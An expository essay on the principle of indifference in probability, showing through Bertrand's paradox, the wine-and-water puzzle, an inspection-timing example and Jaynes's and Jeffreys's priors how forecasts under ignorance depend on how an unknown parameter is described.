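# The Principle of Indifference and forecasts that depend on how an unknown parameter is described

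## Forecasting when a parameter is wholly unknown

The principle of indifference says to give outcomes equal probabilities when there is no reason to expect one more than another, such as one half for each side of a coin or one sixth for each face of a die. Jacob Bernoulli and Pierre-Simon Laplace built much of the early mathematics of probability on this idea. But when the unknown is a quantity that can take any value in a range, the same event can receive different probabilities depending on whether the forecaster spreads probability evenly over, for example, a time or the corresponding rate. This is a problem for anyone forecasting the behaviour of something new, such as an untried machine or a recently trained AI system.

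### Chance and ignorance

A forecast about a system usually combines a model with a value for each of the model's parameters. A parameter is a quantity that fully or partly determines what the system will do, and the model is the rule for deriving outcomes from the parameter values.

An urn makes a convenient example. Bernoulli, in *The Art of Conjecturing, Part 4*, which appeared in 1713 after his death, imagined 3,000 white and 2,000 black pebbles hidden in an urn. Someone draws a pebble, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. The model here is that every pebble is equally likely to come out at every draw. The parameter is the share of white pebbles, written θ, and the forecast for the next draw is

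P(white | θ) = θ,

where the bar means "given".

The person who filled the urn knows that θ is 3/5 but still cannot tell which colour will come next. This uncertainty is due to chance, because the results vary from draw to draw while θ stays fixed. Someone who does not know the urn's contents is also uncertain about θ itself, and this uncertainty is due to ignorance. Drawing more pebbles reduces the ignorance. By Bernoulli's theorem, enough draws make the probability that the observed ratio of colours falls within narrow limits around the true ratio as close to certainty as one likes. The chance remains however many pebbles are drawn, so even the best guess about the next colour has only a 3/5 probability of being right.

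Neither Bernoulli nor Laplace thought that chance was a basic feature of nature. Bernoulli argued that once a die has left the hand with a given position and velocity, it cannot fall any other way, and that people call eclipses necessary and dice contingent only because they can calculate eclipses. On that view, all uncertainty is ignorance. It is still useful for a forecaster to distinguish variation between throws from ignorance of a parameter. Repeated throws produce fairly stable frequencies that a forecaster can record. An unknown parameter of a single system has one value throughout, so no record can show how often different values occur.

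*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of an 1814 essay, gives an example in which the uncertainty comes from ignorance and not from chance. One of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls, and the other two hold only white. Laplace puts the probability that a ball from urn C is black at 1/3 for someone who knows nothing more, 1/2 for someone who learns that A holds white balls, and 1 for someone who learns that both A and B do. The contents of urn C are the same in all three cases, so the probabilities describe what the observer knows.

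### The principle and its name

Bernoulli used the rule without stating it in general form. He wrote that the faces of a die are alike and its weight is uniform, so there is no reason for one face to turn up more easily than another. Laplace made the idea part of the definition of probability. The forecaster first reduces the possibilities to equally possible cases, by which Laplace meant cases "such as we may be equally undecided about in regard to their existence". The probability of an event is then the number of cases that favour it divided by the number of all cases.

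The rule acquired its names later. According to a short historical note, *The Principle of Indifference*, the German writer Johannes von Kries was probably the first to state it as a principle in its own right, in 1886, and he called it the principle of insufficient reason. The economist John Maynard Keynes found that kind of title clumsy and supplied the modern one. As Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, stated the rule, if there is no known reason for asserting one of several alternatives rather than another, then relative to that knowledge all of them have equal probability. For n alternatives, exactly one of which is true,

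P(each alternative) = 1/n.

The rule applies only when there is no known reason to favour one alternative over another. Keynes pointed out that the alternatives always differ in some known respect, so the forecaster must first judge that difference irrelevant. Black and white balls differ in colour, which normally has no bearing on which one a hand will pick. But the difference matters a great deal if the black balls are iron, the white ones are tin, and the person drawing uses a magnet. In Bernoulli's example, one of three ships is reported lost. Considering only the number of ships, each is equally likely to be the wreck. A forecaster who remembers that one of them was old, badly rigged and under an inexperienced captain should no longer divide the probability evenly.

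### Why the rule works for a die

Applied carelessly, the rule gives absurd results even for a die. Someone with no reason to prefer "a six" or "not a six" might give each a probability of one half, even though "not a six" covers five faces. To exclude such cases, Keynes added the condition that the rule does not apply if the forecaster knows that one of the alternatives splits into two or more possible alternatives of the same form. The condition excludes this pair because "not a six" splits into five separate faces. "A six" could be split into a six near the edge of the table and a six near the middle, but those are places, not faces, so the division is not of the same form. Everyone who counts a die's faces therefore arrives at the same list of cases.

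The cases on a fixed list must also be equally probable. Laplace discussed the probability of throwing heads at least once in two tosses of a coin. D'Alembert had counted three cases (heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and tails twice) and obtained 2/3. Laplace's answer was 3/4, because heads on the first toss covers two of the four possible results of a pair of tosses and so has probability 1/2, while the other two cases have probability 1/4 each.

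Laplace could treat the four results of two tosses as equally likely because he knew something about coins. The philosopher of science John D. Norton has pressed this point. People make dice as close to perfect cubes as they can and roll them vigorously, so the equal probabilities have a physical basis. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton contrasts two tossed coins with two coins that simply lie on display. Fair, independent tosses give each of the four arrangements of heads and tails a probability of 1/4. The coins on display may belong to a collector who wants visitors to see both sides, in which case one head and one tail is close to certain. As Norton describes it, the principle of indifference takes the phrase "no reason to favour" from the first kind of case and applies it alone to every other kind. The rule's success with dice therefore supports it less than it seems to, because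 a person who rolls a die knows a good deal about how it will behave.

### Priors and densities

A forecaster who does not know a parameter's value can still assign probabilities to its possible values. A prior is the probability distribution the forecaster assigns to the parameter before using the evidence in question. The forecast is then the average of the event's probabilities under each value, weighted by the prior probability of that value.

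P(event) = Σ P(event | θ) × P(θ)

van Elst (2018), in *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference*, traces this style of reasoning, in which new evidence revises a starting distribution, to Thomas Bayes and Laplace, who developed it independently in the eighteenth century. Laplace's smallest example shows every step. An urn holds two balls, each of them white or black. Two draws, with the ball put back each time, both give white. Either one ball is white or both are, and Laplace started by giving these two hypotheses equal probability. Two white draws have probability 1/4 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, so after the draws the hypotheses stand at 1/5 and 4/5. The probability that the third draw is white is then

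(1/5 × 1/2) + (4/5 × 1) = 9/10.

The draws supplied the 1/4 and the 1. The equal starting weights came from indifference.

Many parameters are continuous, meaning that they can take any value in a range, and then no single value can usefully carry a probability of its own. The forecaster uses a density instead, a function p(x) that spreads the total probability of 1 over the range. The probability that the parameter X lies between c and d is the area under the density between those points:

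P(c < X < d) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken from c to d.

A density is probability per unit of the parameter. It can be greater than 1, and its numerical value changes with the units.

The simplest density is flat. A uniform prior on a range from a to b has p(x) = 1/(b − a) everywhere in the range, so that intervals of equal length have equal probability:

P(c < X < d) = (d − c)/(b − a).

Giving equal probability to intervals of equal length looks like the natural extension of giving equal probability to the faces of a die. Laplace made this extension without much comment. He wrote that when the probability of an event is unknown, it may be taken as any value from zero to one, and his calculation gives those values equal weight.

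A parameterisation is a choice of which quantity describes the unknown. If x describes a system, y = g(x) describes it just as fully, provided that g is one-to-one. For example, the duration and average speed of a journey of known length determine each other, so a traveller who reports the speed instead of the duration is describing the same journey.

### A fault and an inspection

Suppose a machine has a hidden defect that will cause a single fault T hours after startup, unless someone removes the defect first. The engineers know from the design that T is between 1 and 100, but they know nothing else about it. An inspector will arrive at hour 10 and remove the defect if the fault has not yet occurred. Will the fault occur before the inspection?

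In this simple model, T determines the outcome. The fault comes first if T is less than 10, and otherwise the inspector does. All of the uncertainty comes from not knowing T, and none from chance, so in this respect the case is more like Laplace's three urns than the urn of pebbles.

That number is wholly unknown in the sense that it lies in a stated set of values and no evidence favours any value in the set. The engineers still know the limits, which are enough to settle some questions. An inspection in the first half hour would certainly come before the fault, and one at hour 120 would certainly come too late. An inspection at hour 10 could come before or after the fault.

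The range from hour 1 to hour 100 has no final list of cases to count, as a die has faces, because any stretch of time can be divided into shorter ones. Keynes concluded that his condition fails for ranges of this kind. The forecaster could spread probability evenly over the hours, but could equally well spread it evenly over 1/T, the rate of faults per hour, and nothing in the machine's design determines which to choose.

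Few real parameters are wholly unknown. Engineers usually have a hunch, a comparison with an older machine, or a theory of how the defect develops, and any of these would give them reason to favour some values of T over others. The case of complete ignorance is useful because it isolates what the principle of indifference contributes on its own.

### Why forecasts of dangerous behaviour often start here

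Bernoulli saw that games of chance are exceptional because their inventors designed them so that players could count the cases. Nobody can count the diseases that might kill a person or the ways the weather might change, so he proposed using records instead. If 200 of 300 men of the same age and constitution as Titius died within ten years, then Titius dies in that period in about twice as many cases as he survives.

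The remedy requires a record of similar cases, which forecasters of dangerous behaviour often lack. A new kind of system has no history, and the forecaster does not know how similar it is to predecessors that do have one. Scholars raised a version of this objection with Bernoulli, pointing out that new diseases keep appearing. He conceded that old observations can mislead when conditions change, and replied that people must then make new ones. This is sound advice for a disease that strikes many people, but it helps much less when the first new observation would be the accident people are trying to prevent.

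Laplace's best-known calculation shows how much depends on the length of the record. Starting from a uniform prior on an unknown chance, he found that an event which has happened n times in a row will happen the next time with probability

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands why the sun rises. With no observations (n = 0), the same formula gives a probability of 1/2, which comes entirely from the uniform prior. A forecaster is in this position on the first day of a new system's operation.

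Bernoulli advised people in doubt to put off acting until they learn more and, if they cannot wait, to choose whatever seems safer or more probable. A person who must jump from a burning house should jump from a lower floor rather than the roof. That choice requires no probabilities, because the lower floor is plainly less dangerous. The operator of the faulty machine may have a harder choice. Moving the inspection forward to hour 5 would cost money, and whether it is worth the cost seems to depend on how likely an early fault is. Laplace's general rule for such decisions was to multiply each gain or loss by its probability and compare the products, which the operator cannot do without a probability for an early fault.

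Not everyone agrees that total ignorance can be expressed as a probability. In the nineteenth century the English logician W. S. Jevons gave a probability of one half to the statement "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", because a reader who had never heard of such a thing could reasonably give no other number. George Boole, in a passage that Keynes quotes against Jevons, held that entire ignorance of an event corresponds to the indefinite form 0/0 rather than to 1/2. Norton traces the disagreement to the wording of the principle, which he thinks combines two claims. He accepts as a truism of rationality that someone without a reason to prefer one possibility should not prefer it, but he rejects the second claim, that the resulting state of mind is always one of equal probabilities.

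The engineers can accept the first claim, since they have no reason to prefer an early fault to a late one. Whether they can then derive a probability for hour 10 depends on the second claim, that ignorance determines a single probability. If that claim is false, it remains unclear what a forecaster can say.

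## How the choice of parameter changes the probability

Suppose the engineers accept that ignorance determines a single probability and try to calculate it for the inspection at hour 10. They know only that T lies between 1 and 100, and they still have to decide which quantity to spread the probability over.

### Three answers for hour 10

One engineer thinks in hours and gives equal probability to equal stretches of time. Nine of the 99 hours come before the inspection, so

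P(T < 10) = (10 − 1)/(100 − 1) = 9/99 ≈ 0.09.

Another describes machines by their fault rate, R = 1/T. A fault at hour 1 corresponds to a rate of 1 per hour and a fault at hour 100 to a rate of 0.01 per hour. The fault comes before hour 10 exactly when R is above 0.1. If equal intervals of R have equal probability, then

P(R > 0.1) = (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.01) = 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91.

A colleague who thinks in orders of magnitude uses the logarithm of T. In base 10 it runs from 0 to 2, and the inspection falls at 1, so

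P(log T < 1) = (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5.

The three engineers have the same evidence and the same model, agree on which values of T bring the fault before the inspection, and have made no arithmetic mistakes, but their answers lead to different decisions. If an early fault would cost £100,000 and cancelling the run would cost £30,000, the expected loss from going ahead is about £9,000 for the engineer who works in hours, £50,000 for the one who works in logarithms and £91,000 for the one who works in rates. Only the engineer who works in hours would run the machine, because the other two expect to lose more by running it than by cancelling.

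Changing the units of T does not change the probability. In minutes, the favourable range is 540 out of 5,940, which is again 9/99, because converting hours to minutes stretches every interval in the same proportion. Using the reciprocal or logarithm of T can change the probability because it stretches some parts of the range more than others. The interval from hour 1 to hour 2 takes up about 1% of the range of T, 15% of the range of log T and just over half of the range of 1/T.

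### The change-of-variables formula

A probability distribution does not have to change when someone describes the unknown differently. Suppose a parameter X has density p(x), and Y = g(X) is another parameter, with g smooth and one-to-one. A small interval of width dx around x corresponds to a small interval of width dy around y. Both intervals contain the same possible states of the system, so they must have the same probability:

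p_Y(y) |dy| = p_X(x) |dx|.

Dividing by |dy| gives the change-of-variables formula,

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) × |dx/dy|.

The derivative corrects for the stretching by making the density per unit of y larger where a small step in y covers a large step in x. The absolute value keeps the density positive for functions such as 1/T, which fall as T rises.

The formula converts the density of the engineer who works in rates into a density over hours. Her density is 1/0.99 at every rate. Since R = 1/T, the size of dR/dT is 1/T², so her density over hours is 1/(0.99 T²). It is about 1.01 per hour at hour 1 and about 0.0001 per hour at hour 100. A prior that looks neutral about rates therefore makes an early fault much more likely than a late one.

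| Uniform in | Density over hours | Half the probability lies before | P(fault before hour 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1/99 | hour 50.5 | 0.09 |
| log T | 1/(T ln 100) | hour 10 | 0.50 |
| 1/T | 1/(0.99 T²) | about hour 2 | 0.91 |

Each row of this table is consistent on its own. An engineer who has settled on a density can report it in hours, rates or logarithms, and the probability of a fault before hour 10 stays the same. The contradiction arises when someone assumes a uniform density for each parameter in turn. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) explains in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* that a change of coordinate preserves all probabilities if the underlying measure changes with it, whereas declaring the new coordinate uniform is a new assumption. Standard probability theory covers only the change of coordinate. Swanson (2025) observes in *The Principles of Probability*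 that the principle of indifference has no rigorous formulation in standard theory and serves only as a heuristic, and then constructs a formal logic in which to state it.

The same difficulty arises with wavelength and frequency, which are inversely proportional for light. Visible light has wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. In Norton's example, someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book could give equal probability to wavelengths from 400 to 500 nanometres and to those from 600 to 700. The corresponding frequency bands are about 150 and 70 terahertz wide, so indifference over frequency would make the first band more than twice as probable as the second.

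### Why almost any answer is possible

The three engineers have not exhausted the possible answers. Suppose an engineer spreads probability evenly over T raised to some power k, where k is not zero. Then

P(T < 10) = (10^k − 1)/(100^k − 1) = 1/(10^k + 1).

Setting k = 1 gives the answer for hours, and k = −1 gives the answer for rates. As k approaches zero, the probability approaches one half, which is the answer for the logarithm. Indifference over T² (k = 2) gives about 0.01, and indifference over 1/T² (k = −2) gives about 0.99. The engineer can obtain a chosen probability q by setting k = log₁₀((1 − q)/q).

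The general result does not depend on powers. Let p(x) be any smooth density that is greater than zero throughout the range from a to b. Define a new parameter u as the probability that p assigns to values below x:

u = F(x) = ∫ p(t) dt, taken from a to x.

Statisticians call F the cumulative distribution function. It rises from 0 to 1 without ever levelling off, because p is positive everywhere, so each value of x has its own value of u. The derivative du/dx is p(x), and the change-of-variables formula gives

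p_U(u) = p(x) × 1/p(x) = 1.

Every smooth, strictly positive density on an interval is therefore uniform in some parameterisation. Even a prior that puts 99% of its probability in the first ten hours is the "indifferent" prior for someone who describes the machine by F(T), where F is that prior's cumulative distribution function.

An event can therefore have any probability strictly between 0 and 1, provided that it covers some positive length of the range and leaves some positive length uncovered. The forecaster draws a smooth, positive density with the desired area over the event and uses its cumulative distribution function as the parameter. Such an event cannot have probability 0 or 1, because a positive density gives some probability to both the covered and uncovered parts of the range. In every parameterisation, a fault at exactly hour 10 has probability 0, because it covers no length,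 and the inspection at hour 120 comes after the fault with probability 1. A fault before hour 10 is also never more probable than a fault before hour 20, because the second event includes the first.

Keynes reached a version of this conclusion in *A Treatise on Probability*, using an example from von Kries. The specific volume of a substance (its volume per unit of mass) lies between 1 and 3. Indifference over specific volume makes the ranges 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 equally likely. Density is the reciprocal, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. Its midpoint, 2/3, corresponds to a specific volume of 1.5, so indifference over density makes specific volumes of 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 3 equally likely. Keynes added that indifference over a suitable function of specific volume would make the parts of any division of the interval equally likely.

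The three parameters that engineers might actually use already give probabilities from 0.09 to 0.91, so the problem remains even if most of these functions are contrived and nobody would describe a machine by F(T). Keynes also thought that the choice between volume and density was only a convention of measurement. Substances can be ordered by density, but equal differences between the numbers need not correspond to equal differences in the quality itself. This seems less convincing for time, since one hour is as long as another, but that is no evidence that a fault is equally likely to occur in each hour.

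### Wine, cubes and chords

A defender of the principle could still claim that some descriptions are better than others, for example that duration is more fundamental than rate. The puzzle of wine and water, which comes from the mathematician Richard von Mises, makes this reply difficult. In the version given by Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, a glass holds a mixture in which the ratio of water to wine, x, lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water, 1/x, then also lies between 1/2 and 2. How probable is it that x is below 1, so that the glass holds less water than wine? Indifference over x gives

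(1 − 1/2)/(2 − 1/2) = 1/3.

In terms of the other ratio, the same event is that 1/x exceeds 1, and indifference over 1/x gives

(2 − 1)/(2 − 1/2) = 2/3.

Exchanging the words "water" and "wine" turns one description into the other, so every feature of one ratio has a counterpart in the other. Norton concludes that neither ratio can be the right place for a uniform prior. If the two descriptions are symmetrical, the forecaster should use the same density function for both, which requires

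p(1/x) × (1/x) = p(x) × x.

Setting x = 2 shows that the density at 1/2 must be four times the density at 2, so the density cannot be flat. Here the principle conflicts with the symmetry of the problem as well as with the result of applying it the second time.

The answers differ more when the ratio of the two liquids can vary more. In *Indifference*, van Fraassen considers 10 cubic centimetres of liquid, of which at least one is water and at least one is wine, and asks how probable it is that at least five are water. Indifference over the proportion of water gives 0.5. The ratio of wine to water can range from 1/9 to 9, and so can the ratio of water to wine. Indifference over wine to water gives 0.1, and indifference over water to wine gives 0.9.

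Van Fraassen's best-known example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, so faces can be up to 4 square centimetres and volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres. A cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm exactly when its faces are smaller than 1 square centimetre and its volume is below 1 cubic centimetre. Yet the probability that the next cube has an edge below 1 cm is 1/2 if indifference is applied to edge length, 1/4 if it is applied to face area and 1/8 if it is applied to volume. Van Fraassen considers this more serious than an ambiguity, because the appeal of indifference comes from the idea that essentially similar problems should have the same solution, and these three statements of the problem differ only in wording.

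The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous case in 1889. Someone draws a chord at random across a circle of radius 1. Bertrand found three answers for the probability that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- 1/3, from indifference over the endpoints. Fix one end at a corner of the triangle. The chord is longer than the side when the other end falls on the opposite arc, which is a third of the circumference.
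- 1/2, from indifference over the distance from the centre. The chord is longer than the side when this distance is less than 1/2, and the distance can be anything from 0 to 1.
- 1/4, from indifference over the midpoint. The midpoint must fall inside a circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area of the whole.

The cause is the same as with the machine, although the geometry makes the problem look more complicated. The length of a chord depends only on its distance d from the centre. Indifference over distance makes d uniform, while indifference over midpoints makes d² uniform, because area grows with the square of distance. Indifference over endpoints gives a uniform distribution to the angle whose cosine is d, which runs from 0 to 90 degrees and exceeds 60 degrees for the long chords. A forecaster could also treat the length itself as uniform between 0 and 2, which gives a long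 chord a probability of (2 − √3)/2, or about 0.13. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the problem as a proof that labelling invariance fails, meaning roughly that relabelling the outcomes does not always preserve uniform probabilities.

### The finite version

Replacing the range with a finite list does not remove the difficulty, although Bertrand blamed infinity and, according to Keynes, wanted to exclude every problem with an infinite number of cases. The engineers could divide the range of T into 99 intervals of one hour, nine of which would come before the inspection, or divide the range of R into 99 intervals of 0.01 per hour, 90 of which would correspond to a fault before the inspection.

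Keynes hoped to save the principle by treating intervals of equal length as the alternatives. Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, objected that this brings back the contradiction between density and specific volume. A. Nitsche had made a related proposal in 1892, which was to count the smallest physically distinguishable intervals. Keynes replied that a forecaster may not know how many there are, and that counting them might only introduce another conventional scale.

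Churchill and Williams (2026), in *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*, apply the same idea to chords. They place n points evenly around the circle, draw every chord that joins two of them, and pick one with equal probability. With 100 points there are 4,950 chords, and exactly one third of them (1,650) are longer than the side of the triangle. They build a second set by spacing midpoints evenly along radii. With 99 midpoints on each of 100 radii, 4,900 of the 9,900 chords are longer than the side, and the share approaches one half as the midpoints become denser. Both sets are finite and evenly spread, and every chord within a set is equally likely.

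In a simple finite example from Keynes, someone who knows nothing about the areas or populations of countries wonders where a certain man lives. Under the Principle of Indifference, the man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. By the same reasoning, he is as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. Dividing the possibilities into three countries gives France a probability of 1/3, while dividing them into two regions gives it 1/2. Keynes rejected the reply that knowing the British Isles have two parts makes them more likely, because the number of subdivisions someone can name is not evidence about where people live.

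Keynes's condition that alternatives must not split into others of the same form would rule out "the British Isles" here. But it does not fix France's probability at 1/3, because splitting Great Britain into England, Scotland and Wales reduces it to 1/5. Splitting France into regions would raise it again. If a forecaster divides France into m parts and everywhere else into n parts, indifference over the parts gives France a probability of m/(m + n), which can be any fraction between 0 and 1. The probability therefore depends on how the forecaster partitions a finite list, just as it depends on the choice of parameter for a range.

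Choosing the finest partition doesn't help when the competing partitions are equally fine, as in an example from Norton. A diamond-shaped board has 13 squares in five rows of one, three, five, three and one, and its columns follow the same pattern. Someone has chosen one square by an unknown method. Indifference over the rows gives the top and bottom squares a probability of 1/5 each. Both are in the central column, which must therefore have a probability of at least 2/5. Indifference over the columns gives that column 1/5. A forecaster could instead apply indifference to the 13 individual squares, which would give the central column 5/13, but this third answer needs its own justification.

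The choice of list also affects what people conclude from evidence. In an example that Keynes takes from von Kries, two cards from different packs lie face down, and someone turns one over and finds that it is black. A forecaster who started with equal probabilities for the four arrangements of red and black still gives a probability of 1/2 that the other card is black. One who started with equal probabilities for "both black", "both red" and "one of each" raises that probability from 1/2 to 2/3, because a pair of black cards was twice as likely as a mixed pair to show black.

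### Unstated procedures and pure ignorance

Bertrand concluded that none of his three answers is false, none is exact, and the question is badly posed. Many later writers have agreed, because "draw a chord at random" doesn't specify how the chord is drawn. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, call this missing specification the easy problem. Throwing a stick across the circle gives 1/2, tossing two pebbles onto the circumference gives 1/3, and tossing a single pebble into the disc to mark the chord's midpoint gives 1/4. These answers do not contradict one another, because each is for a different procedure.

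Where a physical procedure exists, experiments can show which description suits it. van Fraassen illustrates this with Buffon's needle, an eighteenth-century problem about a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, indifference over the needle's angle gives a 1/π (about 0.32) probability that the needle crosses a line. Indifference over how far the needle extends towards the nearest line gives 0.25. People have carried out the experiment several times, and the results agree closely with 1/π. These results, rather than the principle of indifference, show that the angle was the better choice.

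The faulty machine is a different kind of problem, because no throw determined its value of T and the engineers have no series of similar machines to examine. The cube factory is a sampling problem for someone who knows how the factory sets its machines, and a problem of pure ignorance for someone who knows only the maximum size.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi also described the hard problem of what "at random" should mean when the object is specified but nobody knows how it is thrown. They answer it by averaging over all the ways of throwing the object. For the stick, this average is the same as a uniform prior on its position. Shackel (2024), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, objected, among other things, that the same averaging gives different answers when the chords are labelled differently.

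Sassoli de Bianchi now accepts the central mathematical claim of this objection and has proved it as a theorem. No probability distribution on an interval stays the same under every relabelling that cuts the interval into pieces, stretches or shrinks them, and puts them back in any order. If relabellings could only rearrange pieces of equal length, those pieces would need equal probability, and only the uniform distribution would stay the same. But a relabelling can squeeze the first half of the interval into its first quarter. That quarter would then hold probability 1/2, while the uniform distribution gives it 1/4. Averaging therefore depends on a notion of equal size that it cannot supply. He argues that this notion must come from a model of the physical object, for example from the symmetries of a straight stick on a flat floor.

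That defence is reasonable for sticks and pebbles, but it doesn't help the engineers. They could average their answers, and the mean of 9/99, 1/2 and 0.90/0.99 is exactly 1/2. But adding indifference over T² lowers the mean to about 0.38. The average depends on which parameters are included, so the result still depends on how the unknown is described.

Calling such questions badly posed also creates a problem for the principle. Van Fraassen points out that anyone who already knew which parameter should be uniform would not need the principle, whose purpose was to supply the probabilities missing from an incomplete description. Norton adds that even if one description has a special status, the paradox returns for a forecaster who doesn't know which one it is. A defender of the principle therefore needs a rule for choosing the parameter that a forecaster can apply without knowing how the parameter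 got its value.

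## Rules that try to single out one prior

The best-known rules for choosing a prior rely on symmetry, on the experiment that would measure the parameter, or on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Each can give the engineers a definite probability of a fault before hour 10, but only if they specify something beyond what they know, which is that T lies between 1 and 100.

### Symmetry and the choice of units

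The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that forecasters should be indifferent between equivalent problems rather than between events. Two people with the same information should give the same probabilities, so any detail missing from the statement of a problem should not affect the answer. The changes that leave a problem equivalent, such as moving or rescaling it, form a transformation group, and the prior has to stay the same under all of them.

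Jaynes (1973), in *The well-posed problem*, used this method on Bertrand's chords. Bertrand did not say how large the circle is or where it lies, so the answer should be the same for a larger circle, a smaller one, or one a little to the side. Suppose straws fall on a floor, and let d be a straw's distance from the centre of a circle of radius R. For circles of every size to give the same result, the probability that d is less than x must have the form

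P(d < x) = (x/R)^q

for some positive q. Indifference over distance corresponds to q = 1 and indifference over midpoints to q = 2, while indifference over endpoints does not fit the formula at all. If q were anything other than 1, straws near the centre would be unusually rare or unusually common. But a circle drawn slightly to one side has a different centre, and the same straws cannot be unusually rare around every point on the floor. So q must be 1, and the probability that the chord is longer than the side of the triangle is 1/2.

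Jaynes also claimed that this distribution is by far the most likely to appear in an experiment, because any other would require more skill from the thrower. However, in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Drory (2015) argues that the method can reproduce every answer that indifference gives. For example, if the chord is chosen by picking two points on the circumference, requiring the result to stay the same when either point moves around the circle gives 1/3. Drory also describes a simple experiment that agrees with a symmetry argument but not with Jaynes's solution, and concludes that the method still depends on an explicit procedure for selecting the chord.

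The same approach can be used for a waiting time whose unit is unspecified. Let p be the density for T in hours, and suppose that a second engineer uses a unit with q units to the hour (60 for minutes). By the change-of-variables formula, the second engineer's density p′ satisfies

p′(qt) × q = p(t).

If both engineers are equally ignorant, Jaynes argued, they should use the same function, so p′ = p. Setting t = 1 then gives

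p(q) = p(1)/q

for every positive q, so the density must be proportional to 1/t. Over all positive times this density has an infinite total, and statisticians call such a prior improper. Cutting it off at hours 1 and 100 gives 1/(T ln 100), which is the prior of the engineer who works in logarithms, and the probability of a fault before hour 10 is 0.5.

This rule improves on plain indifference because it gives equivalent priors whether the engineer starts from hours or from the fault rate. Applying the argument to the fault rate R gives a density proportional to 1/R, and the change-of-variables formula converts this to the same density over hours that starting from hours gives. The same holds for T² or any other power of T, because the logarithm of a power of T is a multiple of log T.

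Jaynes's argument singles out one prior by assuming that a change of unit leaves the engineers' knowledge unchanged. Norton denies this, because someone measuring in minutes and someone measuring in seconds both know that the first number will be a sixtieth of the second, so swapping their descriptions does change something. Jaynes presumably thought this difference too small to matter. That is plausible, but the argument then rests on plausibility rather than symmetry. The limits add to the problem because they also depend on the unit, running from 1 to 100 in hours and from 60 to 6,000 in minutes.

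The engineers must also decide which details count as unspecified. If they did not know when the clock started, shifting all times by the same amount should not change their prior, and only a flat density meets that condition. This argument does not apply to the faulty machine, because T is measured from startup. Someone who knew neither the unit nor the starting point would need a density that is both flat and proportional to 1/t, and no such density exists.

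### Jeffreys's prior

The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys based a prior on the experiment that would provide evidence about the parameter. His rule uses Fisher information, named after the statistician R. A. Fisher, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in the parameter θ:

I(θ) = E[(d log p(x | θ)/dθ)²].

Here x is the data, and E is the average over the data that the experiment could produce if θ were the true value. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of this quantity:

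p(θ) ∝ √I(θ).

Suppose someone describes the same unknown by another parameter, φ. By the chain rule, the derivative of log p with respect to φ is the derivative with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. Squaring and averaging gives

I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)²,

and taking square roots gives

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|.

Jeffreys's priors for θ and φ are related by the change-of-variables formula for densities, so a forecaster who applies Jeffreys's rule to φ gets the same prior as one who applies it to θ and then converts the result. Unlike the uniform prior, Jeffreys's prior is invariant under every smooth, one-to-one change of parameter.

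The engineers cannot yet use it, because their model contains no chance. T is the exact hour of the fault, so the data would reveal it completely and the Fisher information does not exist. Suppose instead that the fault strikes at random and that T is the average waiting time, which still lies between 1 and 100. A standard model for this is the exponential distribution, in which a fault at time t has density

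p(t | T) = (1/T) e^(−t/T).

The derivative of log p with respect to T is (t − T)/T². Its average square is the variance of t, which is T², divided by T⁴:

I(T) = T²/T⁴ = 1/T².

Jeffreys's prior is therefore proportional to 1/T, and the probability that the average waiting time is below 10 hours is 0.5. The probability that the fault occurs before hour 10 is different, because a machine with a long average waiting time can still fail early. Averaging 1 − e^(−10/T) over the prior gives about 0.60.

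Jeffreys's prior gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints are equally easy to tell apart by experiment. In the exponential model, an average wait of 1 hour is as easy to tell from one of 2 hours as 50 hours is from 100, so the ranges from 1 to 2 hours and from 50 to 100 hours have equal probability. The principle is sensible, but this result depends on the exponential model. If the fault instead came at hour T with a normally distributed error of about an hour for every T, the Fisher information would be constant, so the prior would be flat in hours and the probability that T is below 10 would be 0.09. If the engineers planned to measure the fault rate with a meter whose error was the same at every rate, the prior would be flat in rates and the probability would be 0.91.

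Jeffreys's prior depends on the choice of experiment instead of the choice of parameter, and any smooth, positive density on the range is the Jeffreys prior for some experiment. If an instrument measures some function g(T) with a constant error, the Fisher information is proportional to the square of dg/dT, so Jeffreys's prior is uniform in g(T). If g is the cumulative distribution function of the desired density, the prior is that density.

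The choice can matter even when the experimenters use the same model and obtain the same data. Suppose that a bent coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads. One person plans to toss it ten times and another plans to toss it until the first head. Each toss contributes Fisher information of 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The first plan always has ten tosses, while the second has 1/θ tosses on average, so the Jeffreys priors are

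- p(θ) ∝ 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) for ten tosses (the binomial plan)
- p(θ) ∝ 1/(θ√(1 − θ)) for tossing until the first head (the negative binomial plan).

Suppose both people see nine tails followed by a head. The probability of that sequence is θ(1 − θ)⁹ under either plan. But the first person's probability for heads on the next toss is 1.5/11, or about 0.14, and the second person's is 1/10.5, or about 0.10. They began equally ignorant about the coin and saw the same tosses, but they disagree because they had different plans for when to stop tossing.

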